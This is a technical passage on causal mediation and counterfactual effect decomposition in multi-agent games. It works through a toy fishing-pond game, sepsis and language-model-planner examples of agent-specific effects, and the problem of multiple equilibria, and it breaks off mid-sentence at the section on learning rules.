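\text{total effect} &= Y(\text{E2}) - Y(\text{E1}) \\
\text{controlled direct effect at } \pi &= Y(\text{E2}, \pi) - Y(\text{E1}, \pi) \\
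\text{natural direct effect} &= Y(\text{E2}, \pi_B(\text{E1})) - Y(\text{E1}) \\
\text{natural indirect effect} &= Y(\text{E1}, \pi_B(\text{E2})) - Y(\text{E1}).
\end{aligned}
$$

If A has the team reward, each environment has only one equilibrium. In E1, A restrains itself and B grabs, while in E2 both restrain themselves. The total effect is −1. A never changes its behaviour, so the direct effects are 0 and the natural indirect effect is −1.

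"Indirect" has a broader meaning here than it had for the reward swap. The dynamics node has its own arrow to B's policy, so B can respond to the new pond even if A does nothing new, as in this example. B responds to A's reward only by responding to A's policy. Holding B's policy fixed therefore removes B's response to A from both effects, and it also removes B's response to the pond from the effect of the dynamics. Pearl also defines path-specific effects, which can separate these two responses by blocking one arrow into B's policy and leaving the other open.

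The direct effect of the dynamics can also include changes that occur without either agent adapting. If the outcome were the total harvest, with A on the team reward and B held at restraint, moving from E1 to E2 would raise the harvest from 6 to 8 even though neither agent acted differently.

### The choice of reference policy

A controlled direct effect depends on the policy at which B is held fixed. If B restrains itself with probability $p$ in E2, a selfish A grabs when $p$ is below 1/2, and the effect of the reward swap is −1. When $p$ is above 1/2, a selfish A restrains itself and the effect is 0. At $p = 1/2$, a selfish A is indifferent, so the effect can take any value from −1 to 0.

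The choice can reverse whether environment or objective has the larger effect. The table gives the controlled direct effect on the number of grabbers when B has a selfish reward but its policy is held fixed at the one stated.

| B's policy | A's reward from selfish to team, in E2 | Pond from E1 to E2, with A selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Always grabs | −1 | 0 |
| Always restrains itself | 0 | −1 |

When the partner grabs, changing the agent's objective affects its behaviour but changing the environment does not. The reverse is true when the partner restrains itself. Two laboratories that held different partners fixed could therefore both measure correctly and still reach opposite conclusions from the same game.

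One option is to average over B's possible policies, as long as it is clear what the average covers. Didelez and colleagues define a standardized direct effect, which draws the mediator from a stated distribution that stays the same while the cause changes. They liken this to comparing death rates in two places by applying one age distribution to both. Suppose B's policy is to grab in 70% of training runs and show restraint in the other 30%, and A adapts to whichever policy it meets. The standardized effect of the reward swap is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0 = −0.7. If every run instead used one B that grabbed at random 70% of the time, a selfish A would always grab and the effect would be −1.

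Didelez and colleagues advise against subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect and treating the remainder as the indirect effect. Suppose B is a script that always grabs. The swap then has a total effect of −1, and its controlled direct effect with B held at restraint is 0. Subtraction would give an "indirect effect" of −1 through B, even though B cannot react to anything.

### What each effect is good for

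The total effect predicts what happens if a designer changes a reward and everyone trains again, but it can hide effects that cancel out. Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, use the example of a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which makes clots more likely, so the total effect could be zero. The same could happen with a reward swap in a game where the co-player, B, takes whatever A leaves. A would take less, B would take more, and the count would not change.

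Controlled effects suit a designer who knows or can set what the co-players will do, for instance because A will work alongside a fixed program. Pearl gives the example of a drug that causes headaches in some patients, who then take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. A doctor deciding whether to encourage aspirin would want to know the drug's effect with a set dose of aspirin and with none. A manufacturer who wants to know whether the drug would still work if it stopped causing headaches needs the natural direct effect, which is the drug's effect when each patient takes as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug.

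Pearl's other example, which is closer to games, is a firm considering whether to conceal a decision from a competitor. The firm wants to know the decision's natural direct effect, which excludes the competitor's reaction. If the firm is instead considering a bluff, where the competitor reacts to a decision the firm never carries out, it wants to know the natural indirect effect.

In the pond game, secretly giving A the team reward stops one agent from grabbing. Convincing B that A has the team reward, while A stays selfish, stops both, provided A knows that B has been deceived. If A does not know, it keeps grabbing and only B stops. In E1 the deception would have no effect, because a selfish B grabs there whatever it believes about A. An authority that could change either A's reward or B's belief about it would therefore need to know which pond it was dealing with.

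Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2020), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, sort these uses by purpose. Natural effects are for explaining a total effect that has occurred. A controlled or standardized effect is often a better match for predicting what an intervention on the cause and the mediator would do. Asking whether the reward or the co-player's reaction produced a behaviour is therefore a question for natural effects, while the choice of which opponent to test the new reward against depends on prediction.

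### Two worlds at once

The natural direct effect depends on $Y(t, \pi_B(s))$, the outcome when A has the team reward and B has the policy it would have had if A were selfish. This outcome combines two hypothetical worlds, one where A's reward changes and one where it does not.

This is a serious objection when the subjects are people. Pearl, crediting Robins and Greenland, explains that one would have to test the same patients twice, with and without the drug. Nobody can find out how much aspirin a treated patient would have taken untreated, and randomly assigning patients to two groups does not help, because each patient is still in only one. Steen and Vansteelandt make the more general point that no data show how the outcome under one treatment is related to the value the mediator would have had under the other. Researchers have to assume that the two are independent, perhaps after accounting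 for other variables. Some causal models include this assumption. Others, which Robins favours, contain only claims that an experiment could in principle check, and these do not determine the natural effects on their own.

The design of an experiment can occasionally avoid the problem. Didelez and colleagues mention placebos, which give treated and untreated patients the same belief that they may be receiving a drug, so that belief can't explain any difference between them. This fails if patients notice the drug's side effects.

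Simulated agents offer a more general reply, because an experimenter can store and reuse them. In Pearl's notation, a variable $u$ stands for everything that makes one individual different from another. For a program, this is the code and the random seed, the number that determines all its "random" choices. Running the program again with the same seed is testing the same individual twice. Four training runs per seed are enough:

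1. Train both agents with A selfish, and save B's policy.
2. Train both agents with A on the team reward, and save B's policy.
3. Train A on the team reward against the B saved in the first run.
4. Train A on the selfish reward against the B saved in the second run.

If training reaches the equilibria described above, the four runs will have 2, 0, 1 and 0 grabbers, which are enough to calculate all the natural effects. The third run produces the combination that nobody can observe in patients.

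The reply does not work if some of the players are people, or programs that the experimenter cannot copy. One may also doubt that a seed identifies "the same agent" under two reward functions, because once the rewards differ, A's experience differs too, and the same random numbers lead to unrelated choices.

Ogburn and VanderWeele describe a related obstacle called a recanting witness, a variable that the cause affects and that affects the outcome both through the mediator and by another route. In most settings, researchers cannot work out natural effects from data when there is a recanting witness. This theorem concerns graphs without cycles, but A's policy fits the description. The natural direct effect requires A to harvest with its new policy while B responds to A's old one. Storing B avoids the problem because the experimenter produces this combination instead of inferring it from other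 data.

### Interventional effects

Researchers who can't store the agents, or who distrust seed matching, can use interventional effects. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) recommends these for cases where the cause affects a variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome. The experimenter gives each individual a mediator value drawn at random from those that occur in the whole population under a given condition, rather than the value that individual would have had under that condition. The data come from two ordinary experiments, one that sets A's reward and records which policies B learns, and another that sets both A's reward and B's policy.

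The two kinds of effect can differ. Suppose that half of all seeds produce an adaptable A, which best-responds as usual. The other half produce a stubborn A, which always grabs when it is selfish but restrains itself under the team reward. The number of grabbers in E2 is then:

| | Selfish, B grabs | Selfish, B restrains itself | Team, B grabs | Team, B restrains itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptable A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
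| Stubborn A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose also that with selfish rewards, an adaptable A and its partner learn not to grab, while the partner of a stubborn A learns to grab. The average number of grabbers is then (0 + 2)/2 = 1. With the team reward nobody grabs, so the total effect is −1.

For the natural direct effect, each A keeps its own partner. The swap changes nothing for an adaptable A and removes one grabber for a stubborn A, so the average effect is −0.5. For the interventional direct effect, each A meets a partner drawn at random from the selfish runs, where half the partners grab. The average is (2 + 0 + 2 + 1)/4 = 1.25 with selfish rewards and (1 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5 with the team reward, so the effect is −0.75.

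The interventional indirect effect compares partners from the selfish runs with partners from the team runs while A has the team reward. It is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The two interventional effects add up to −1.25 rather than the total effect of −1. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* therefore describes their sum as only an analogue of the total effect. The two figures differ because random pairing puts stubborn agents with restrained partners and adaptable agents with grabbing ones, pairs that training together never produces.

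Didelez and colleagues still consider standardized effects more relevant in practice, because one can rarely carry out the intervention that a natural effect describes. That argument is weaker for agents whose policies can be saved, because an experimenter who has saved every run can calculate both kinds of effect. A difference between them shows that it matters which A learned alongside which B.

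## Splitting one action's effect between later agents and the state of the world

Suppose two trained agents have played a game once and it went badly. Would a different action at one step have helped, and would the improvement have come from the agents' later choices or from changes in the state of the world? In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) split the effect of a single action into these two parts, keeping every policy fixed and intervening on an ordinary decision node.

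### Replaying a recorded episode

The model is a Markov game with a last step. Each state depends on the previous state, the agents' actions and a random number $U$. Each action depends on the current state and another random number:

$$S_t = f(S_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, U^{S}_t) \qquad A_{i,t} = g_i(S_t, U^{A}_{i,t}).$$

The random numbers together determine the whole episode. To find out what would have happened under another action, one works out which random numbers fit the record, changes the action and reruns the episode with those numbers. Many sets of numbers may fit, so Triantafyllou and colleagues draw 100 sets and average the results.

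Let $a^*$ be the recorded action and $a$ the alternative. Write $Y(x, z)$ for the expected outcome, given the record, when the action is $x$ but all later choices are the ones that agents would have made after $z$. The recorded outcome is then $Y(a^*, a^*)$, and the effects are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{total counterfactual effect} &= Y(a, a) - Y(a^*, a^*) \\
\text{agent-specific effect} &= Y(a^*, a) - Y(a^*, a^*) \\
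\text{state-specific effect} &= Y(a, a^*) - Y(a^*, a^*).
\end{aligned}
$$

For the agent-specific effect, the original action still affects the world, but all agents that act later, including the one whose action changed if it acts again, behave as if the alternative had happened. For the state-specific effect, the alternative action affects the world, but these agents repeat their recorded actions.

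### Why one term runs in reverse

Like natural direct and indirect effects, the agent-specific and state-specific effects need not add up to the total effect. For example, suppose B sees A's choice in the pond game and copies it. Both agents grabbed in the recorded episode. The alternative is that A restrains itself, and the outcome is the total harvest.

| What changes | A's choice | B's choice | Harvest in E1 | Harvest in E2 |
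|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Grab | Grab | 2 | 2 |
| A's action and B's response | Restrain | Restrain | 6 | 8 |
| B's response only | Grab | Restrain | 4 | 3 |
| A's action only | Restrain | Grab | 4 | 3 |

In E1 the total effect is 4, with 2 through B and 2 through the pond. In E2 the total effect is 6, but the parts through B and the pond are only 1 each, because most of the gain requires both agents to show restraint.

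Theorem 3.3 of Triantafyllou and colleagues accounts for the missing 4 fish by measuring the state-specific effect from the other end. It starts in the world where A restrained itself and B responded, then puts A's original action back while B still acts on the alternative. This reverse state-specific effect is $Y(a^*, a) - Y(a, a)$, which in E2 is 3 − 8 = −5. The theorem then follows by the same algebra as Pearl's identity:

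$$\underbrace{Y(a,a) - Y(a^*,a^*)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\left[Y(a^*,a) - Y(a^*,a^*)\right]}_{\text{agent-specific}} - \underbrace{\left[Y(a^*,a) - Y(a,a)\right]}_{\text{reverse state-specific}}.$$

In E2 this is 6 = 1 − (−5), so 1 of the 6 fish is attributed to the path through B and 5 to the path through the pond. One could equally well reverse the agents' term instead, and B would then account for 5 of the 6 fish.

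### A treatment that failed

The main example is a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round an AI system recommends one of eight treatments, and a clinician accepts it or substitutes another. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier.

In one failed episode, the clinician accepted antibiotics with mechanical ventilation at step 10. Triantafyllou and colleagues estimate that if the clinician had replaced the ventilation with vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. The recorded outcome counts as 0, so the total effect is also 0.82.

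The agent-specific effect is about 0.374, or 45.6% of the total. This is the chance of success if the patient had still received ventilation at step 10, but the AI and the clinician had then acted as they would have after vasopressors. The other 0.446, or 54.4%, passes through the patient's state.

### Dividing the two parts further

Dividing the 0.374 between the clinician and the AI requires an agent-specific effect for each of them alone. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) introduced this measure, in which the chosen agents act as they would have after the alternative action and the others repeat their recorded actions. The separate effects rarely add up to the joint one. Among 8,728 alternative actions with a total effect of at least 0.8, drawn from 600 failed sepsis episodes, the discrepancy was as large as 95%.

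Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result. It lets the agents respond one after another, records how much each one adds, and averages over all possible orders. If $E_C$ and $E_A$ are the effects through the clinician and the AI alone, and $E_{CA}$ is the effect through both, the clinician's share is

$$\phi_C = \tfrac{1}{2} E_C + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(E_{CA} - E_A\right).$$

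The shares always sum to $E_{CA}$. Agents who never add anything get zero, and agents who always add the same amount get equal shares. An agent's share depends only on what it adds, and never falls when it adds more. A theorem Young proved in 1985 implies that no other rule has all these properties. However, the number of effects to estimate grows exponentially with the number of agents.

In the failed treatment, the AI's later choices account for 26.5% of the total effect and the clinician's own later choices for 19.1%. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using such figures to assign blame. A clinician who could not have predicted the AI's responses would bear 73.5% of the blame for the action at step 10. That percentage depends on which term is reversed, so using it to judge a clinician would need a separate justification.

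As one would expect, the clinician's part of the agent-specific effect fell when the experimenters made the clinician more trusting, and so less likely to override the AI. It reached zero under complete trust.

The states' part needs a different rule. Let $D$ be the difference between the two outcomes in the reverse state-specific effect for one set of random numbers, so that the effect is the average of $D$. Now reveal the random numbers step by step, in order of time. Each step removes some of the remaining variance in $D$, and its share of the effect is

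$$\psi_k = \frac{\text{variance removed at step } k}{\text{total variance of } D} \times \text{reverse state-specific effect}.$$

In the sepsis case, almost all of the effect goes to the patient's state at step 13. Knowing what that state would have been removes nearly all the uncertainty about the effect. In a wider test on 437 actions, a few states also usually received most of the effect.

This rule assigns credit for unpredictability, which is not the same as importance. Suppose a changed action reliably saves 10 fish at one step and, depending on a coin toss, saves either 0 or 2 more at the next. The average effect is 11 fish, and the rule attributes all 11 to the coin toss. If nothing is random, as in the pond example, the rule gives every state zero and leaves the states' part undivided. The random numbers at each step also include those used to choose the agents' actions, so a state's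 share can reflect chance in the policies as well as in the dynamics.

### A language model giving instructions

In the second experiment, two actors collect and deliver coloured objects on a grid. The planner, a Llama 2 language model, tells the actors what to pick up and where to take it. The actors learned to follow such instructions through reinforcement learning. Some cells carry random penalties, which are much smaller for an actor holding an object of the cell's colour.

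In the recorded episode, both actors delivered pink objects, and the total reward was 183.2. Triantafyllou and colleagues force the second actor to pick up a green object instead. The planner redirects that actor to the green delivery point along another route, while the first actor behaves as before. In one sampled replay the total reward is 199.0, so the effect is 15.8.

The published rewards are detailed enough to split this replay by hand. On its new route the second actor crosses four green cells and incurs penalties of 10, 15, 15 and 15. With the old pink object and the same luck, the penalties would have been 40, 50, 50 and 50, which is 135 more in total. If nothing else about the rewards changes, the new route with the old object would give 199.0 − 135 = 64.0.

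| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-specific effect | 64.0 − 183.2 | −119.2 |
| Reverse state-specific effect | 64.0 − 199.0 | −135.0 |
| Total effect | −119.2 − (−135.0) | 15.8 |

The rerouting alone would have had a negative effect, but the matching object more than offset it. Percentages would be useless here because the two parts have opposite signs and each is more than seven times the size of the total.

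The Shapley value assigns the whole agent-specific effect to the second actor. The first actor gets zero because it did not react. The planner also gets zero, although it reacted, because its instructions change nothing unless an actor carries them out. But the second actor changed its route only because the planner told it to, so the planner's zero would mislead anyone looking for the source of the new route.

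When the experimenters changed the planner's instruction instead of the actor's choice, the total effect was the same, but all of it passed through the agents because an instruction cannot alter the grid directly. The split therefore depends on where in the chain of command the experimenters intervene, even when the actors do exactly the same things.

### Keeping the same luck

All these calculations require an assumption about what "the same random numbers" means under a different action. Suppose patients survive with probability 0.4 on ventilation and 0.7 on vasopressors (both figures are invented), and one patient has died on ventilation. Whether vasopressors would have saved that patient depends on the assumption.

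One possibility is that a single number between 0 and 1 measures the patient's luck. Patients on ventilation die if it is at most 0.6, and patients on vasopressors die if it is at most 0.3. The patient who died had a number between 0 and 0.6, and half of that range lies above 0.3, so the answer is 0.5. If luck under one treatment is independent of luck under the other, the answer is 0.7. If vasopressors save everyone whom ventilation would not, it is 1. All three models give the same survival rates for each treatment, so no clinical trial could distinguish them.

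*Agent-Specific Effects* chooses the first of these models by assuming noise monotonicity. Under this assumption, the values of each variable have an order, and a higher random number never leads to a lower value when the variable's parents stay the same. If this holds for every variable and one knows the orders, the transition probabilities and policies determine all the effects above. Any Markov game with fixed policies has a model of this kind. This means that the assumption does not restrict what the agents and the environment can do, but also that ordinary data cannot refute it.

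With two outcomes, such as death and survival, the choice of order makes no difference. A patient's state in the simulator combines heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen, glucose and diabetes, and has no obvious order. The researchers tested how much this matters in two ways:

- In a game where six agents move through a small network and the true model is known, they calculated the effects of 854 actions using wrong orders. The errors could be large, though they were fairly small when the order was exactly reversed. That exception is no surprise, because reversing an order pairs up outcomes in the same way.
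- In the sepsis simulator, where the true model is unknown, they repeated the analysis with five other random orders. The average patterns stayed much the same.

The second result is more reassuring about averages over thousands of actions than about a single figure such as 0.82. All five alternatives also satisfy noise monotonicity, so the test varies the order but not the assumption itself.

A more cautious approach is to calculate the range of answers across all compatible models. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, derive formulas for such ranges for a single decision-maker. For the patient above, the range is 0.5 to 1. It narrows to 0.5 to 0.7 if one also assumes that seeing an outcome cannot make it less likely under another action. The average range for a single transition was about 0.14 wide in their sepsis model and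 0.55 wide in a very noisy grid. Uncertainty can build up over many steps, so the range for a whole episode may be much wider.

Uncertain transition probabilities widen the ranges further. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) estimated the return of a policy on a less noisy grid, where the true value was 333. Their average bounds were 249 and 387 when they knew the exact probabilities, and 183 and 398 when they learned the probabilities from 10,000 episodes.

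### Fixed policies, and rewards inside the state

The split between agents and states differs from the split between objective and environment, though the two are similar. Triantafyllou and colleagues never change a reward function, and they count rewards as part of the state. In the grid replay, the 135 points that pass through the state are a difference in penalties. In a mechanised diagram, the rule that sets those penalties would belong to the reward functions.

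The policies also have causes that the method leaves out. The AI in the sepsis simulator learned from altered dynamics, in which antibiotics worked better than they really do and vasopressors worse, so it recommends vasopressors less often than the clinician would. This may be why it did not recommend them at step 10, but the decomposition takes the AI's policy as given and attributes none of the effect to the AI's training.

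In E2 of the pond game, a selfish B that sees A's choice does best by copying it. An agent rewarded only for matching A would copy it too, so the split would again be 1 fish through B and 5 through the pond. But if B were trained with the team reward, it would restrain itself whatever A did. A's restraint would then raise the harvest from 3 to 8, with all 5 extra fish coming through the pond. B's objective therefore affects both the total effect and the split, but finding that out requires training B again.

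## When a game has several equilibria

If both agents can adapt, the game may have more than one equilibrium, and a causal question about it then has more than one answer. Freezing the agents' policies avoids this problem only until they train again.

The pond game has this problem in E2 when both agents are selfish. Since an agent gains $1 - 2p$ by grabbing when its partner restrains itself with probability $p$, it does best to match a partner that always does the same thing, and is indifferent at $p = 1/2$. This gives three equilibria, with different distributions over what happens at the pond:

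| Equilibrium in E2 | Nobody grabs | One agent grabs | Both grab | Expected grabbers | Expected total harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Each restrains itself with probability 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 4 |
| Both grab | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Earlier, we calculated a total effect of −2 for switching A to the team reward in E2, assuming that the agents began in the last of these equilibria.

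### The full table for the pond game

B is always selfish. The expected number of grabbers for each combination of environment and A's reward function is:

| | A selfish | A on the team reward |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | 2 | 1 |
| E2 | 0, 1 or 2 | 0 |

When A is selfish, moving the pond from E1 to E2 therefore changes the number of grabbers by −2, −1 or 0, and when A has the team reward, it changes the number by exactly −1. Switching A's reward changes the number by −1 in E1 and by −2, −1 or 0 in E2. So the equilibrium can change which cause has the larger effect, even before one decides how to rank the causes.

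The table also shows that an intervention can add or remove equilibria. In E1, the only equilibrium for two selfish agents is for both to grab. Moving to E2 keeps that equilibrium and adds two more. If A's reward is then changed to the team reward, only mutual restraint remains. Mishra and colleagues therefore define an intervention as a function from one set of probability distributions to another, where each set has one distribution for each rational outcome.

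The cycle between the policies makes several equilibria possible. In a causal model without cycles, one can work out each variable from its causes in turn, so the same inputs always give the same result. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers et al., 2016) shows that a model with cycles may have several solutions or none. In E2, leaving randomisation aside, the best responses amount to "A does what B does" and "B does what A does". Both statements are true when both agents grab and when neither does.

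### Ways to report a set of answers

Hammond and colleagues define the answer to an interventional question as a set. With $R(\theta')$ again the set of rational outcomes after a pre-policy intervention, the answer for an outcome $Y$ is

$$\left\{\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Y; \theta'] \;:\; \pi \in R(\theta') \,\right\}.$$

For a post-policy intervention, $R(\theta)$ replaces $R(\theta')$.

The set can have far fewer members than there are equilibria. The job market game has infinitely many equilibria, but they fall into three kinds, in which the worker's expected utility is 5, 4 or 3.5. It is 5 whenever no worker goes to university, regardless of what the firm would do with a graduate. Equilibria with the same outcome can have different outcomes after an intervention, as they did when the secret order sent every worker to university.

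One way to summarise a set of equilibria is to state what holds in at least one of them or in all of them. Computer scientists check multi-agent systems for such properties, which *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) calls rational verification. When A is selfish, moving from E1 to E2 stops grabbing altogether in at least one equilibrium and increases it in none.

A claim about every equilibrium of a certain kind is trivially true if no equilibrium of that kind exists, so it is informative only when at least one does. *Principal-Agent Boolean Games* (2023) considers a principal who sees some of the agents' choices and wants to know whether they achieved a goal. In one example, the game has two equilibria, and neither fits what the principal saw. It is therefore true that the agents achieved the goal in every equilibrium that fits, but false that they achieved it in some equilibrium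 that fits. Likewise, E1 has no equilibrium in which a selfish B restrains itself, so any claim about how many fish the pond yields in every such equilibrium is true.

Upper and lower bounds keep more of the numerical information. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (2022) explains how to compute them for a change in policy by searching the changed game for the equilibria that minimise and maximise the outcome. If the data leave the players' payoffs uncertain, one repeats the search for every set of payoffs consistent with the data, then combines the ranges. For the pond, the bounds on the effect are −2 and 0, but they do not show that −1 is the only value in between that belongs to an equilibrium.

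The remaining option is to assign each equilibrium a probability and take the average. Liu and colleagues define the effect of guiding one agent this way. They take the probability of the desired payoff, averaged over the equilibria that remain possible under the guidance, and subtract the same average without it. If $w_1$ is the probability of the mixed equilibrium in E2 and $w_2$ that of mutual grabbing, the average effect of moving from E1 to E2 is

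$$w_1 + 2w_2 - 2.$$

If all three equilibria are equally likely, the average is −1. It is also −1 if mutual restraint and mutual grabbing each have probability 1/2. But in that second case the agents always do the same thing, so no round has exactly one grabber, whereas half the rounds in the mixed equilibrium do. Anyone who cares about more than the average should therefore keep the distributions separate.

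### Narrowing the set

A stricter definition of equilibrium can remove some of the answers. Counting only equilibria without randomisation, for example, would leave effects of −2 and 0. But the changed game may have no such equilibrium. Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, give an example that works for any odd number of firms. With three firms, suppose that firm 1 profits from entering a market exactly when firm 2 stays out, firm 2 when firm 3 stays out, and firm 3 when firm 1 stays out. If firm 1 enters, firm 2 must be out, so firm 3 must be in, which requires firm 1 to be out. Assuming that firm 1 stays out also leads to a contradiction. Kline and Tamer therefore allow randomised choices in the changed game, even if the observed behaviour can be explained without them.

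Another candidate is the strong Nash equilibrium, in which no group of agents can all gain by changing their policies together. In E2, only mutual restraint qualifies, because two agents in either of the other equilibria would both gain by switching to restraint. But in E1, two selfish agents who both grab get 1 each and could get 3 each if they both showed restraint. E1 therefore has no strong Nash equilibrium, so the effect of moving from E1 to E2 is undefined.

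One can also keep the ordinary definition and add a rule for choosing among the equilibria. If agents settle on the equilibrium that is best for everyone, they both restrain themselves in E2 and the effect is −2. If they prefer the action with the better worst case, they grab, because grabbing always brings at least one fish and restraint may bring none. The effect is then 0. Both rules are plausible, and nothing in the payoffs favours one over the other. (For trained agents, the learning rule does the selecting, which makes it a separate cause.)

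### Carrying an observed equilibrium into the changed game

A counterfactual question starts from an observed outcome, which can narrow the set of possible equilibria. Suppose two selfish agents fished in E2 for many rounds and both grabbed every time. What would they have done if A had had the team reward? The changed game has only one equilibrium, in which nobody grabs, so the effect is −2.

A single round in which both agents grab would be weaker evidence. It rules out mutual restraint, but the mixed equilibrium also produces that outcome a quarter of the time. Hammond and colleagues' definition removes only equilibria that make the observation impossible, so two of the three would remain. If all three were equally likely beforehand, the probability of the mutual-grabbing equilibrium after this round would be 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8, and that of the mixed equilibrium would be 0.2. The expected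 number of grabbers in later rounds would be 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, and switching A's reward would lower the number of grabbers by 1.8 on average.

The reverse case, where the changed game has several equilibria, is harder. Suppose both agents grabbed in E1. Should that affect what we conclude they would have done in E2?

#### Recomputing every policy

Hammond and colleagues mostly use what they call the simplicity principle, under which any policy can change after a pre-policy intervention. The answer for E2 is then 0, 1 or 2 grabbers, the same as without any observation.

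This can discard clearly relevant information. Suppose another two selfish agents, C and D, fish in a separate pond, which is in E2, and both have been restraining themselves. Someone switches A to the team reward in the first pond, which is in E1, and the number of grabbers there falls from 2 to 1. If every policy is open again, C and D might also start to grab, so the effect on the total number of grabbers could be −1, 0 or +1, although nothing connects the two ponds. The principle even allows an intervention that changes nothing to have an effect. If we "set" the second pond to E2, where it already is, C and D could still end up in any of the three equilibria.

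#### Keeping as much as possible

Hammond and colleagues describe an alternative called the closest possible world principle. Under this principle, one divides the policies into groups whose members depend on each other, then goes through the groups in order of influence. A group keeps its observed policies if the intervention leaves its set of rational policies unchanged. Otherwise, one recomputes them. C and D now carry on as before, so the effect of A's new reward on the total is −1. The principle also ensures that an intervention that changes nothing has no effect.

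For A and B themselves, the principle makes no difference to the move from E1 to E2. Their two policies form one group, which goes from one equilibrium to three. Both policies are therefore open again, even though the agents were both grabbing before and mutual grabbing is still an equilibrium.

The principle is also sensitive to tiny changes. Suppose the agents restrain themselves in E2, and the harvest from mutual restraint rises from 4 fish each to 4.1. The gain from grabbing becomes $1 - 2.1p$, so in the mixed equilibrium each agent now restrains itself with probability 0.48 instead of 0.5. Mutual restraint and mutual grabbing are still equilibria, but the set of equilibria has changed, so one has to recompute both policies. The result could be a switch to mutual grabbing, even though mutual restraint now yields slightly more fish.

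Under a stronger form of inertia, agents would keep playing the observed equilibrium whenever it is still an equilibrium. Two agents who grabbed in E1 would then keep grabbing in E2, and the effect would be 0. This assumption makes sense if the agents continue training from their existing policies. If they retrain from scratch, their behaviour in E1 gives no particular reason to expect the same in E2.

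#### Borrowing from other ponds

Economists often instead carry over the rule that determines which equilibrium players in a given situation end up in. *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models* (Canen and Song, 2020) sets out when this is valid. For example, a region might have many ponds, each with two selfish agents. In 70% of the ponds already in E2, both agents restrain themselves, and in the other 30% both grab. The average number of grabbers per pond in E2 is 0.6, so the predicted change for a pond that moves from E1 to E2 is −1.4.

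The prediction relies on an invariance condition. If a situation has the same possible equilibria before and after the policy, players must also select among them in the same way. Agents in the ponds that move to E2 must therefore settle as those in the existing E2 ponds did. If they kept grabbing out of habit, the condition would fail. Canen and Song also require that the policy changes only a part of the payoffs that everyone can see, and that the data already include the situations it creates. Without such data, the method gives bounds. The method does not cover policies that add players or give them new actions.

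The possible answers for two agents who both grabbed in E1 are then:

| What carries over | Grabbers in E2 | Effect of the move |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 1 or 2 | −2, −1 or 0 |
| Policies of groups whose set of equilibria is unchanged | 0, 1 or 2 | −2, −1 or 0 |
| The observed equilibrium, if it still is one | 2 | 0 |
| The frequencies in other E2 ponds | 0.6 on average | −1.4 on average |

### Whether a set is too weak to use

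Canen and Song object that allowing for every equilibrium can produce ranges too wide for meaningful policy analysis. In the pond example, the range of −2 to 0 leaves open whether moving to E2 would have any effect on two selfish agents.

Still, the range rules out an increase in grabbing, which may be what a cautious authority most wants to know. Sets can also support firm recommendations. An authority that wants no grabbing can get this in some equilibrium by moving the pond to E2, but it must also give A the team reward to get this in every equilibrium.

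The width of the range depends on the outcome being predicted. Blevins and Jeong (2026), in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games*, modelled two firms that can enter and leave a market, and simulated a subsidy for entry in 10,000 versions of the model that had several equilibria. Under a small subsidy, 86% of the versions still had several equilibria, and under one four times as large, 53% did. Where several remained, Blevins and Jeong compared the predictions of the stable ones, which the firms would return to after a small disturbance. In at least 90% of cases, these predictions agreed on how often both firms would be in the market. But the share of time that a particular firm would be active typically differed by about 80 percentage points, because the stable equilibria usually come in mirror-image pairs, with one firm or the other dominating.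 A regulator could therefore predict the amount of competition, but not which firm would survive.

A single number can look more precise only because a person or program has already chosen an equilibrium. Blevins and Jeong also tested an estimation program that assumes there is only one equilibrium. The program started its search with identical values for both firms, so it could find only the symmetric equilibrium, which is unstable. When the data came from a stable equilibrium, it picked the wrong one in all 500 trials and underestimated the profit from a monopoly, whose true value was 2, by about 0.9 on average. Something similar could easily happen with the pond. A program that starts with both agents grabbing half the time in E2 would find that neither can gain by changing, stop at once and report an effect of −1.

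An assumption about selection can still be worth making if one states it and can check it. Canen and Song applied theirs to a law that restricted flights from Dallas Love Field airport until 2014. An earlier study of the law had allowed for every equilibrium and reported the highest probability that each airline would enter the affected routes. Canen and Song instead made single predictions from data collected before the law ended, and these matched Southwest's and United's later behaviour fairly well. They consider the invariance condition reasonable for small policy changes, and in their simulations the errors grew with the size of the violation. For the pond, one could first report the range from −2 to 0, and then −1.4 for readers who accept that ponds newly moved to E2 would settle as the others did.

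## The learning rule as a separate cause

Two selfish agents in E2 can settle in any of three equilibria if each best-responds to the other, but a training run has only one outcome. That outcome depends on the learning rule (the procedure that turns rewards and experience into a policy, including its starting point and settings). If the rule has its own node, a question about retrained agents has a single answer, or a single probability distribution if training is random.

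### Training drawn step by step

To add the node, one replaces each policy node with a series of nodes, one for each update. Let $\pi_A^k$ be A's policy after $k$ updates, $L_A$ its learning rule and $\varepsilon_A^k$ the random numbers that enter the update. Then

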